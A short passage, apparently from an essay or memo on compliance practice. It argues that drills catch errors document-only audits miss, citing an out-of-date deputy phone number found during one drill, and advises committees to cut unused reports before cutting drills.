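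The objection about paperwork is strongest when auditors look only at documents. At the shop, they could have found a complete inventory, a signed escalation path and a full set of approvals, and still not noticed that the deputy's phone number was out of date. That error came to light 34 minutes into a single drill. A committee with limited time should therefore cut reports that haven't led to a question or a change in the past year before it cuts drills.
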